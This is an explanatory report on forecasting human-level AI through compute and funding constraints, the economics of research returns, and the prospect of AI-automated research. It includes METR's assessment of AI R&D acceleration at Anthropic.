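If an AI company's compute bill rises 2.5-fold a year, its revenue must grow by 150% a year to keep pace. Among fast-growing software companies, the growth rate usually drops by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. A company growing at 250% would slow to between 125% and 167% after one doubling, and to between 63% and 111% after two. OpenAI and Anthropic have broken this pattern by keeping growth above 100% at several billion dollars of revenue, so it may not apply to them. If it does, investors will have to cover the widening gap between revenue and compute costs.

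*Takeoff speeds update crunch time* estimates that computing power can keep growing at its current pace until around 2030. After that, money becomes the main problem, because each leading company would need hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres to train its next models and about as much again to serve them. Investors probably won't pay that unless human-level AI looks very close. OpenAI's projections from 2025, which Whitfill and colleagues use, show its compute growing more slowly from about 2028.

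The physical limits look less severe over this period. *Epoch impact report 2025* describes a study of power, chips and data that Epoch AI carried out for Google DeepMind, which found that the bottlenecks could probably be overcome through 2030. But companies have to order power stations, and factories for AI chips and the fast memory those chips depend on, years before they need them. If these lead times lengthen, growth can slow even when there is plenty of money.

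Continuing compute growth at this rate until 2035 would take more money than the world economy now produces in a year, and the largest training run would need about twice the generating capacity of the United States. That can't happen unless AI has already transformed the economy. Anyone who expects human-level AI later than the early 2030s therefore has to forecast what happens after compute growth slows.

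### How much a slowdown would delay AI

Whitfill and colleagues built a model for this purpose. It dates AI by the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, known as its time horizon. They start with two equations:

**Y = F(A × C)**

**dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ**

In the first, the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A. The second is the economic model of research behind Davidson's researcher count, with experiment compute E in place of researchers. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder each further percentage gain becomes.

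The first equation implies that

**growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)**

where ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. The second implies that algorithms can improve at a steady rate only if experiment compute grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. In the long run, the growth of A is therefore λ/β times the growth of E. If training and experiment compute both grow at rate g, then

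**growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g**

Halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. Algorithmic progress can't make up for the slower growth of compute, because it slows along with the experiments.

This holds only if ε is constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it is from the roughly steady growth of both OpenAI's compute and METR's time horizons up to 2025. They also tested it on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share algorithms but differ in training compute. Across about four orders of magnitude, a single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within each family and benchmark, and 95% after they adjusted for inefficient training. They estimated ε at about 0.45. However, they saw signs of diminishing returns at the top of the range, and they don't consider evidence from two model families decisive.

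The historical premise is also weaker than it was. Astral Codex Ten describes time horizons growing faster from around 2024, when developers began letting models compute for longer before answering. If time horizons can grow faster without a matching rise in training and experiment compute, horizon growth and compute are less tightly linked than the equation requires.

If compute grows as OpenAI projects through 2030 and then continues at its 2029–2030 rate, an AI that completes month-long tasks half the time is forecast to arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than if the trend continued. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens while compute is growing slowly. If returns to compute diminish in the way the test gave some evidence for, the delay for an AI that completes week-long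 tasks half the time rises from two years to seven.

The most doubtful assumption is that experiment compute alone drives algorithmic progress. Researchers surely contribute something, so Whitfill and colleagues also try a version in which progress depends on both. If OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. If hiring slows too, which is plausible when the same investors pay for both, the reduction is 50%, as in the original version.

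The result changes much more if AI does the research. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, the paper's estimates imply that the research workforce would have to grow nearly sevenfold a year to keep the time horizon on trend. No company can hire people that fast, but one might be able to add AI researchers at that rate. Whitfill and colleagues assume this won't happen, and say that their forecast holds only until AI can speed up progress without more compute.

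### A worked example

Suppose AI can do 16-hour tasks at the start of 2027, and this time horizon doubles every six months while compute grows fourfold a year. If compute growth slows to twofold a year at the start of 2029, compute will take twelve months to double instead of six, and so will the time horizon.

| Task length | No slowdown | Compute growth halves in 2029 | Delay | Delay if hiring continues |
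|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | September 2028 | September 2028 | None | None |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | Mid-2030 | End of 2031 | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | Early 2032 | Spring 2035 | 3.1 years | 2.6 years |

A slowdown that halves the pace of progress doubles the time from its start to any later milestone. If it begins in 2029, it barely changes a forecast that human-level AI will arrive that year, but it adds eleven years to a forecast of 2040.

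### If the funding collapses

In a funding collapse, which would be more severe than a slowdown, revenue would fall behind computing costs, investors would refuse to cover the difference, and companies would cancel data centres and chip orders. Companies that depend on outside money, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, would be in the most trouble.

Scott Alexander, in the discussion on Astral Codex Ten, guesses that this would slow AI by only a year or two. Google would survive on its other businesses, hire its rivals' researchers and buy their data centres cheaply. Nvidia's margins on its chips are so large that it would cut prices rather than stop selling. If Google gave up, Meta, Amazon or Elon Musk could continue, and if all of them were scared off, China would reach human-level AI two or three years late. He adds that he hasn't thought about it much.

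A reply on the same page points out that even if companies kept buying chips, nobody would build new chip factories, so the compute added each year would stop growing. If the stock of compute has been growing fourfold a year, three-quarters of it is less than a year old. If that same amount were added every year, with no better chips and none retired, the next fourfold increase would take four years and the one after that sixteen more. A delay of a year or two is plausible if the next big step needs only the chips that already exist or are on order, but not if it needs several more years of growth at the old rate.

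In a milder collapse, spending would level off but chips would keep improving, so compute would grow 1.5-fold a year. In the compute-slowdown model, a time horizon that had doubled every six months would then double about every twenty months. Genewein and colleagues are more optimistic. They calculate that even if investment stopped growing, better chips and algorithms would make a given AI task at least four times cheaper each year, so work costing $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Their figure assumes that algorithms keep improving threefold a year. If algorithmic progress slows along with compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, the same work would still cost about $13 million after six years.

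## Human researchers and the supply of ideas

If spending on compute slows, the date of human-level AI depends more on the people who look for better algorithms. In many fields, each further improvement takes more research than the last. If that is true of AI, steady progress requires a research effort that keeps growing. Forecasters often assume "continued scientific progress" without accounting for this effort, as if algorithms improved with time alone.

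### The research production function

Davidson's researcher clock and the compute-slowdown model both rest on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software. With researchers as the input, it is

**growth of A = θ × L^λ × A^(−β)**

A is algorithmic efficiency, also called software efficiency. L is the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the overall speed.

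The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make twice as much progress. In practice, some researchers work on the same idea or wait for one another, so λ is below 1. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers make only about 1.6 times as much progress (2^0.7).

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, then once software has become four times as efficient, the same researchers improve it half as fast in percentage terms.

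Suppose A grows at a constant rate. The left side of the equation then stays the same from year to year, so the right side must too. L^λ rises at λ times the growth rate of L, while A^(−β) falls at β times the growth rate of A. These cancel only if researchers follow the same long-run rule as experiment compute:

**growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of L**

The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research (r), is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If r is 2, doubling the input makes software four times as efficient. If the number of researchers stops growing, software still improves, but by a smaller percentage each year.

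### When a hiring slowdown shows up

For illustration, suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 0.35, so that r is 2. If the research workforce has grown 40% a year for a long time, software efficiency grows 96% a year, since 1.4² is 1.96. If workforce growth then slows to 10% a year, efficiency growth must eventually fall to 21% a year, since 1.1² is 1.21, but the fall takes decades.

| Years after hiring slows | Yearly growth of software efficiency |
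|---|---|
| 0 | 96% |
| 1 | 78% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 5 | 48% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 26% |

The decline is gradual because the workforce is still growing, though no longer fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. Progress that would have taken two years at the old rate now takes 2.4. Five years' worth takes 7.4, and ten years' worth takes almost twenty. These delays are the same for any value of β. A hiring slowdown today would therefore hardly change a forecast of 2028, but it could add most of a decade to a forecast of 2036.

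A compute slowdown shows up sooner because compute has been growing much faster than any workforce. Half of the drop in the table takes about three years, while Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the corresponding half-life for compute is a matter of months.

### How quickly ideas get harder to find

For the American economy as a whole, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated r at about 0.32, and Epoch AI got 0.25 when it repeated the analysis. At 0.32, doubling productivity takes a ninefold increase in cumulative research.

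Software seems to give better returns. The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers measure how much each change improves its play. Epoch AI converted those improvements into equivalent amounts of computation and used the number of tests run on proposed changes as the research input. It estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. At that value, increasing the research input 2.3-fold doubles efficiency.

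Median estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software were all above 1. But each rests on a single average growth rate, so nobody can check how well the equation fits. Epoch AI gives the chess estimate more weight. Chess programmers have an unusually clear measure of success, which AI researchers mostly lack.

### How many researchers there are

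*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) puts the growth of the world's total research effort at less than 5% a year. AI companies grow much faster because they started small and can recruit from elsewhere. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year after late 2022, and that AI companies generally almost double their headcounts each year. Whitfill's compute-slowdown model used 1.6-fold for OpenAI, and headcounts include people who do no research, so the growth in AI researchers, a basic input to forecasts, is uncertain.

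Broader counts are less relevant because most of the people they include presumably don't work on the most advanced models. In 2025 the United States had 220,520 AI authors and inventors, India 50,460 and Germany about 48,500, according to ETV Bharat's *India Holds World's 2nd Largest AI Talent Pool* (2026). The figures appear in Stanford's annual AI Index and, according to ThePrint (2026), come from Zeki, a firm that tracks researchers.

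The number of authors and inventors sets a rough ceiling on hiring. Suppose, for illustration, that the leading companies employ 5,000 researchers in total and double that number every year. In six years they would need 320,000, more than all the authors and inventors in the United States and India. Growth at the recent rate can therefore last a few more years at most, unless companies lower their standards or use AI.

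Higher salaries can't quickly create more experts, since a doctorate usually takes around five years. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States, the country with the most AI talent, has fallen 89% since 2017, including an 80% drop in a single year. The leading companies can outbid other employers and open offices abroad, so the shortage will probably hurt universities and smaller firms first.

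Much of the talent has already left universities. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models in the index for 2025, and universities produced one. OpenAI produced 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. The economists Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues tracked 42,000 AI researchers in the United States over two decades and found that they increasingly moved to large, established firms. The top 1% of publishing scientists in industry now earn $1.5 million more a year than comparable academics, a gap that has grown fivefold since 2001.

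Researchers who move to industry publish less and patent more. This matters for the supply of ideas because companies depend on public research. For example, language models use residual connections, a design inspired by work in computer vision. When a company hires a professor, the field gains no researchers and may lose some of the professor's future papers.

### How fast algorithms improve

Genewein and colleagues used a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, which matches the best-known estimate, published by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues in 2024. Later estimates are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate a sixfold gain. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, estimates 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on how he averages his results. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*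 reviews these and other estimates and gives a best guess of tenfold.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Initial training of language models, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons, allowing for training compute | 3.5× | 2–40× |
| Ho and colleagues | Leading models' scores across many benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× |
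| Scher | Least compute needed to match an earlier model | 16–60× | 2–200× |
| Epoch AI | A judgement covering all stages of training | 10× | 2–50× |

Scher's figures are so high partly because they measure catch-up. For each of a series of scores on an index of benchmarks, he found the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and measured how fast the compute needed fell. The rates for individual scores ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, with a median of 16-fold and a weighted average of 57-fold. His overall guess for the following year was 20-fold, and the range in the table is for that guess.

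Catching up is easier than leading because developers who follow know that the goal is reachable and can train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the larger model's training compute. Distillation helps much less when no better model exists to learn from. Forecasting when the first human-level AI will arrive therefore requires the rate of progress at the frontier. The catch-up rate is more useful for estimating how soon other developers will have one too.

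A commenter on Scher's post also noted that developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, and that newer models often make up for less training compute by computing for longer before they answer. Both trends make progress look faster than it is. The commenter still thought threefold was too low an estimate for catch-up, and predicted that the compute needed to match one recent model would fall about 13-fold within a year.

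Ho and colleagues aim at the frontier. They fit 179 models' results on 38 benchmarks to a single scale of capability, then ask how much of the yearly rise came from compute:

**capability = k × log(training compute) + b**

Here b stands for the quality of the algorithms. To find k, the researchers compare models from the same Llama family, which share a training method but differ in compute. On average k is 0.168, and b rises by 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed for the same capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. However, the first two Llama generations give yearly reductions of fivefold and fourfold, while Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold reduction, and the researchers don't know why. They also assume that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute at every scale.

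### Gains that depend on scale

That last assumption looks wrong. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed well-known improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7-fold, but the improvements together reduced compute only 7.9-fold because they partly overlap.

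The big exception was the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over the older LSTM design was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a higher level that takes more compute. The researchers estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold by extrapolating to the training runs of 2023. The transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data contributed a factor of 3.7. Together, the two account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

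If the transformer's advantage grows with model size, measured algorithmic progress would have continued for years after 2017 even if nobody had had another good idea, because companies were training ever larger models. Gains of this kind shrink when compute stops growing, however many researchers a company employs.

This conclusion extrapolates very far, though, from experiments that used at most about 10^18 operations to models trained with 10^23. The work also left out post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful one, and didn't test improvements in data. Genewein and colleagues hold nearly the opposite view, that efficiency gains come largely from many small changes.

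Better data may explain much of the remaining progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, and Epoch AI notes that tenfold progress a year would imply a millionfold gain between them, although their designs aren't very different. Developers now filter their training text heavily and generate some of it with AI. According to Stanford HAI, careful data selection let the open model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B match Grok 4 on several benchmarks, though Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many parameters. Unlike the transformer's growing advantage, this progress comes from continuing work, so more people might well speed it up.

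### Would more researchers bring the date forward?

They would, but probably not by much while compute limits how many ideas they can test. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replaces L in the production function with a research input that combines labour and compute. Ho and Whitfill supply numbers for OpenAI. In continuously compounded rates, its compute grew at 1.3 a year, its staff at 0.85, and software efficiency at 1.1, which is threefold. They estimate that about two-thirds of research spending goes on compute, and use that share as its weight:

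**growth of research input = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15**

Compute accounts for 0.87 of the 1.15 growth, or about three-quarters, and people account for the other 0.28. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of 0.96.

If a company with these growth rates doubled its research staff overnight and then kept growing as before, its research input would immediately rise by a factor of 2^0.33, or 26%. That increase normally takes two and a half months, so in the long run its algorithms would be two and a half months ahead of schedule. Algorithms provide a little under half the growth in effective compute, so a given capability would arrive about one month earlier. Even if people were the only research input, it would arrive about four months earlier. If staff growth instead fell to 10% a year while compute kept growing, algorithmic progress would eventually slow from threefold to 2.4-fold a year.

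The weights are the weakest part of this calculation. They come from a theory about competitive markets, in which companies divide their money between people and chips according to what each contributes. They are hard to confirm from historical data because staff and compute grew together. *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*, a forum post, estimates that research labour, after allowing for duplication, grew 1.6-fold a year and hardware grew fourfold, while algorithms improved three- to fourfold. Those figures are consistent with either researchers or chips having driven most of the progress.

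Companies with little compute offer a partial test of whether talented people can replace it. If they can, these companies should be able to keep pace with much bigger spenders. Anthropic, for example, spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). But a company that comes close may have done so through distillation, so the comparison doesn't isolate what its researchers contributed. Ho and Whitfill propose a cleaner experiment that would randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and measure how much each group discovers.

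Headcounts also don't measure differences in ability. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives the example of a laboratory that can run only ten large experiments at once. An exceptional researcher picks ten that yield three insights, while a very good one picks ten that yield two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't produce the third insight, because they tend to pick the same experiments. This helps explain why a few researchers earn more than ten times as much as their colleagues. The pay gap doesn't mean they are ten times as productive, because even a small improvement is worth a lot of money when it reaches a billion users.

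All these problems also affect estimates of r. The estimates leave out academic researchers, whose numbers have probably grown more slowly than the companies' staff, and including them would raise r. Using Epoch AI's figure of tenfold progress instead of threefold would roughly double it. But if much of that progress came from training larger models with a few existing ideas, some of the gains attributed to researchers came from the chips, and the true r is lower. That error matters little while people do the research, because their numbers can't grow very fast, but it matters a great deal once AI can do the research.

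## AI systems doing the research

When AI does the research, the size of the workforce no longer depends on how many people a company can hire. The company can add AI researchers by buying chips, or by making its software more efficient so that its existing chips can run more of them. The added researchers can then improve the software again. Whether this loop speeds up or fades depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

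### The feedback condition

The production function for software was

**growth of A = θ × L^λ × A^(−β)**

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of L, and letting θ absorb the constant, gives

**growth of A = θ × A^(λ−β)**

Progress speeds up as A rises if λ is larger than β, because the exponent is then positive, and slows down if λ is smaller. The returns to research, r, equal λ/β, so the threshold is r = 1. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

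The next table is an illustration in which λ is 0.7 and the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 15 months | 8.1 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 2.9 months | 3.6 years |
| 2 | 3 weeks | 2.1 years |

When r is 2, the equation reaches infinite efficiency after 28 months. That can't happen, because there must be some limit to what a given set of chips can do. So r has to fall below 1 eventually, but it is unclear how much software will improve before then.

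The estimates of r in the last section, which include 0.83 for chess software and 0.96 for OpenAI, fall on both sides of the threshold. They are uncertain enough that the true values could be on the other side.

The threshold of r = 1 could also be wrong. The derivation assumes that software which halves the cost of training a model also halves the cost of running one, which needn't be true. It also assumes that better software only increases the number of AI researchers, but it should make each of them more capable too. If L grows as A^1.5, for example, progress speeds up whenever r exceeds 1/1.5, or about 0.67.

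Progress can accelerate sharply even if r is below 1. If AI suddenly multiplies the research workforce by ten, the pace of progress jumps at once, and r only determines whether the faster pace lasts. The value of r may hardly matter to a forecaster who expects human-level AI soon after that jump.

### Experiment compute

The simple condition leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments. Ho and Whitfill's spending shares gave labour a weight of about a third:

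**research input = L^0.33 × E^0.67**

If experiment compute E stays fixed while AI labour grows in proportion to A, research input grows only as A^0.33. Progress then speeds up only if 0.33 × r is greater than 1, so r must be above about 3. The OpenAI estimate of r is far below this threshold, and would still be below it if algorithms had improved tenfold a year instead of threefold.

In practice, companies keep buying chips. The number of AI researchers then grows with both software efficiency and compute, and research input grows at

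**0.33 × (growth of A + growth of compute) + 0.67 × growth of compute**

In the long run, A grows at r times this rate. With an r of 0.96 and OpenAI's compute growth of 1.3 a year, continuously compounded, A grows at 1.8 a year instead of 1.1. Algorithms would then improve about sixfold a year instead of threefold. Including the growth of training compute, effective compute would grow about 1.3 times as fast as before. On these numbers, full automation would bring forward the arrival of human-level AI but would not cause an explosion.

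The weight of a third is doubtful, for the reasons given in the last section, and there are arguments for both raising and lowering it. AI researchers might catch bugs before an expensive run, test ideas on smaller models or choose better experiments, which would get more out of the same chips. But AI researchers also run on chips, which are then unavailable for experiments. One Anthropic researcher, quoted by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and produces podcasts about AI, describes colleagues who "spam 10 ideas at Claude" to see which work. This reduces the thinking people have to do but may increase the demand for experiments.

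### Work that has to happen in order

Some delays would remain even with unlimited chips, because many experiments depend on the result of an earlier one, and a training run is a long sequence of steps, each of which starts from the model that the last step produced.

Suppose a research cycle takes ten weeks, with six for planning, coding and analysis and four for a training run. If AI does the first part ten times as fast, the cycle takes 4.6 weeks, a speed-up of 2.2 times. If AI does it instantly, the four-week training run still limits the speed-up to 2.5 times.

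Running ten such projects side by side helps if they are independent, but much less if the second needs the results of the first. Setting λ below 1 in the production function partly accounts for this, but a fixed λ implies that enough extra labour can always make research faster. A hard limit on sequential speed would eventually make λ fall towards zero. The four weeks in the example aren't fixed either, because researchers could design shorter experiments or stop unpromising runs early.

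### The last tasks

Research also consists of many different tasks, and AI won't learn them all at once. Imagine that each discovery needs a fixed amount of every task. If AI does half the work instantly and for free, people can spend all their time on the other half and finish twice as fast. The general formula is

**speed-up = 1 / (1 − share of the work automated)**

Automating 90% of the work gives a tenfold speed-up, and automating 99% gives a hundredfold one. Going from nothing to 50% therefore adds less speed than going from 90% to 95%. If the automated share rises steadily, research could speed up modestly for years and then very sharply, unless compute or the need to do some steps in order limits the gain first.

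The formula underestimates how much AI speeds up research when researchers can do less of the slow task and more of the fast one. If coding takes almost no time, they might try five designs instead of thinking for a week about which to try. When people have to check the AI's work, the formula overestimates the speedup because it leaves out this new task.

### Three models of automated research

Forecasters have built these mechanisms into larger models. Three of the best known answer somewhat different questions.

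| Model | What AI automates | Main limits | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's takeoff model (2023) | Cognitive tasks in research and the wider economy | Training requirements, compute, diminishing returns, tasks that AI can't yet do | Time from partial to full automation |
| Epoch AI's GATE (2025) | Tasks throughout the economy | Compute, the cost of investing quickly, tasks that AI can't yet do | Paths for investment, output and wages |
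| AI Futures Model (December 2025) | Coding, then research taste | Experiment compute, diminishing returns, the ability needed for each milestone | Dates for the automated coder and later milestones |

Davidson's model ranks cognitive tasks by how much effective compute it takes to train an AI that can do them. As effective compute grows, AI can do more of these tasks, including those in hardware and software research, which makes effective compute grow faster. Spending also rises as AI becomes more useful. Davidson measures takeoff as the time from when AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to when it could do all of them. In 2023 his median estimate was about three years. The result depends heavily on how much more compute the hardest tasks need than the easier ones, which nobody has measured.

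GATE is more of an economic model, in which a planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research on hardware and software. AI that automates more tasks raises output, which pays for more chips and research, so the feedback comes mainly through investment. GATE is therefore useful for estimating how much investment the prospect of automation could justify, but less useful for studying what happens inside one company whose models have begun to do its research.

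The AI Futures Model represents the research process inside an AI company. Coding labour and experiment compute together determine how many experiments the company can run, and research taste determines how much it learns from each. In the model, AI takes over coding first and then improves at research taste, and the model tracks whether the gains in taste are large enough to overcome diminishing returns. Separating coding from taste matters because a company could automate all its coding and still be held back by people who choose mediocre experiments. But taste is very hard to measure, so the model relies on assumptions to convert progress on benchmarks into progress in taste.

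None of these models can establish how much AI is speeding up research today. That takes evidence from companies that are using it.

### What developers' own measurements can show

Code is the easiest output to count. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued in July 2026 that this implies coding agents alone made the company's individual researchers more than twice as productive. He was giving his own opinion, and others at METR disagree.

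The argument depends on how well extra code can substitute for other research work, which economists measure with an elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is zero, researchers need code and other work in fixed proportions. If they used to spend half their time on each, they could at most double their output of code, even if writing it took no time, so an eightfold increase rules out a σ of zero. The higher σ is, the more researchers gain from producing extra code.

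Let g be the speed-up in coding and U the overall gain in a researcher's productivity. If researchers divide their time as well as possible, a standard model gives

**U = [(g^(σ−1) + 1)/2]^(1/(σ−1))**

**increase in code = g^σ × U^(1−σ)**

When σ is 1, U is the square root of g. Setting the increase in code to eight and solving for g and U gives the following.

| σ | Required speed-up in coding | Gain in researcher productivity |
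|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 115× | 2.6× |
| 0.5 | 23× | 2.7× |
| 1 | 8× | 2.8× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 2.9× |

The required coding speed-up varies greatly, but the gain in productivity barely changes. METR explains in the same July analysis that either AI has made coding much faster and extra code is worth little, or the speed-up is smaller and extra code is worth a lot.

Measuring researchers' productivity by lines of merged code assumes that each line is worth as much as it used to be. AI may write longer programs for the same job, or researchers may merge tools they would never have bothered to build before. Making researchers more productive also doesn't speed up improvement in a company's models by the same factor, because experiments still take chips and time.

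Controlled experiments should be more reliable than counts of code, but they have become difficult to run. METR reported in February 2026 that more and more developers were declining to join its productivity study because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who gain most from AI were probably the most likely to decline, which would make the measured speed-up too low. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably measure the time developers spent on each task when they ran several agents at once.

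In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was twice what staff had reported with an earlier model a few months before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and an individual's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's. In May 2026, METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a survey in an earlier risk report. It objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and thought the company had overlooked the chance that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

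Anthropic also estimates how much of its research Claude does from start to finish. 80,000 Hours reports that the share rose from almost nothing early in 2026 to about a quarter by August, with people still supervising. If Claude did a quarter of the work that people would otherwise have done, the formula for the last tasks would give a speed-up of 1.33 times. But some of Claude's share may be work that nobody would have done without AI. The estimate also excludes the help that Claude gives on projects that people lead.

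### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It held around 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the data METR saw included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents and internal measures of algorithmic efficiency.

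METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the staff involved held this view, though some disagreed.

The main published measurement is a 1.9-fold acceleration in benchmark scores since October 2025. It uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, found that Anthropic's models made as much progress on benchmarks in a year as they had between October 2023 and October 2025.

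The result depends partly on unreleased models, three of which Anthropic finished training between July and October. The company's earlier estimate, without the newest data, was 1.7. The internal scores weaken the case that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and did not lastingly speed up, though that is a reasonable conclusion for outsiders who see only the released models.

The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only one way of analysing the data. When METR varied its methods, the estimates ran from 1.1 to 2.9, and when it included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, so that part of the apparent acceleration was catching up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. These explanations have opposite implications, and Bot Mutiny's account doesn't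 indicate that METR could tell which was right.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Anthropic's compute was growing, but no faster than before. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but 80,000 Hours reports that they don't explain why it has lasted so long.

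METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast as before, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate. At METR's low and high figures of 1.3 and 3 times the old rate, the same share would give 1.24 and 2.6 times.

The 80% is much less certain than the acceleration itself. The speed-up began at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help, but this is weaker evidence that AI caused it than it seems, because METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. A new training method can also speed up progress without AI doing much of the research, as happened in 2024. Epoch AI found that several measures of capability began rising faster that year, around the release of reasoning models.

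For now, AI mostly assists human researchers. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described early signs that this might change. This finding is consistent with Claude leading a quarter of the research work if that quarter consists mainly of less important projects.

METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute and data, and found no evidence of any that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. If this is right, the limits described above are not yet severe at Anthropic. But METR changed its view several times as it received more information, and it isn't confident in its conclusion. Readers can't check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted the analysis.

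### What critics and Anthropic have answered

Toby Ord offers the strongest objection in 80,000 Hours' survey of the replies. Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, which usually brings a one-off gain. After allowing for that gain, he finds that the scores have risen only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

Suppose scores used to rise 10 points a year and then rose 19 points in one year. If 5 of those points were a one-time gain from a larger training run, the lasting rate is 14 points a year. Such a one-time gain is possible even if METR is right that the growth of training compute hasn't accelerated, because companies increase compute in steps. A year with a big step will look fast even if average growth over several years is unchanged.

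Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. That is a fair answer to Ord about METR's own beliefs, but outsiders can't use the redacted evidence to test the figure. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, tried to check the result with public data. He expected to cast doubt on it but ended up convinced.

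Another problem is that benchmarks mostly contain tasks with easily verified answers, and AI may be improving more slowly at messy work. Naam's objection, based on real work at OpenAI and Google, supports this concern. It doesn't contradict METR's finding, because models can fall short on real work and still be improving twice as fast on tests, but it makes the finding a weaker basis for predicting when human-level AI will arrive. There is also some evidence that benchmarks can understate progress. METR observes that AI's scores in mathematics haven't accelerated much, even while AI has been solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

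METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like an acceleration.

Anthropic broadly accepts the conclusions. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote that many of them match his own, though he thinks it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research. He defended the redactions by saying that the evidence is commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat. He also promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

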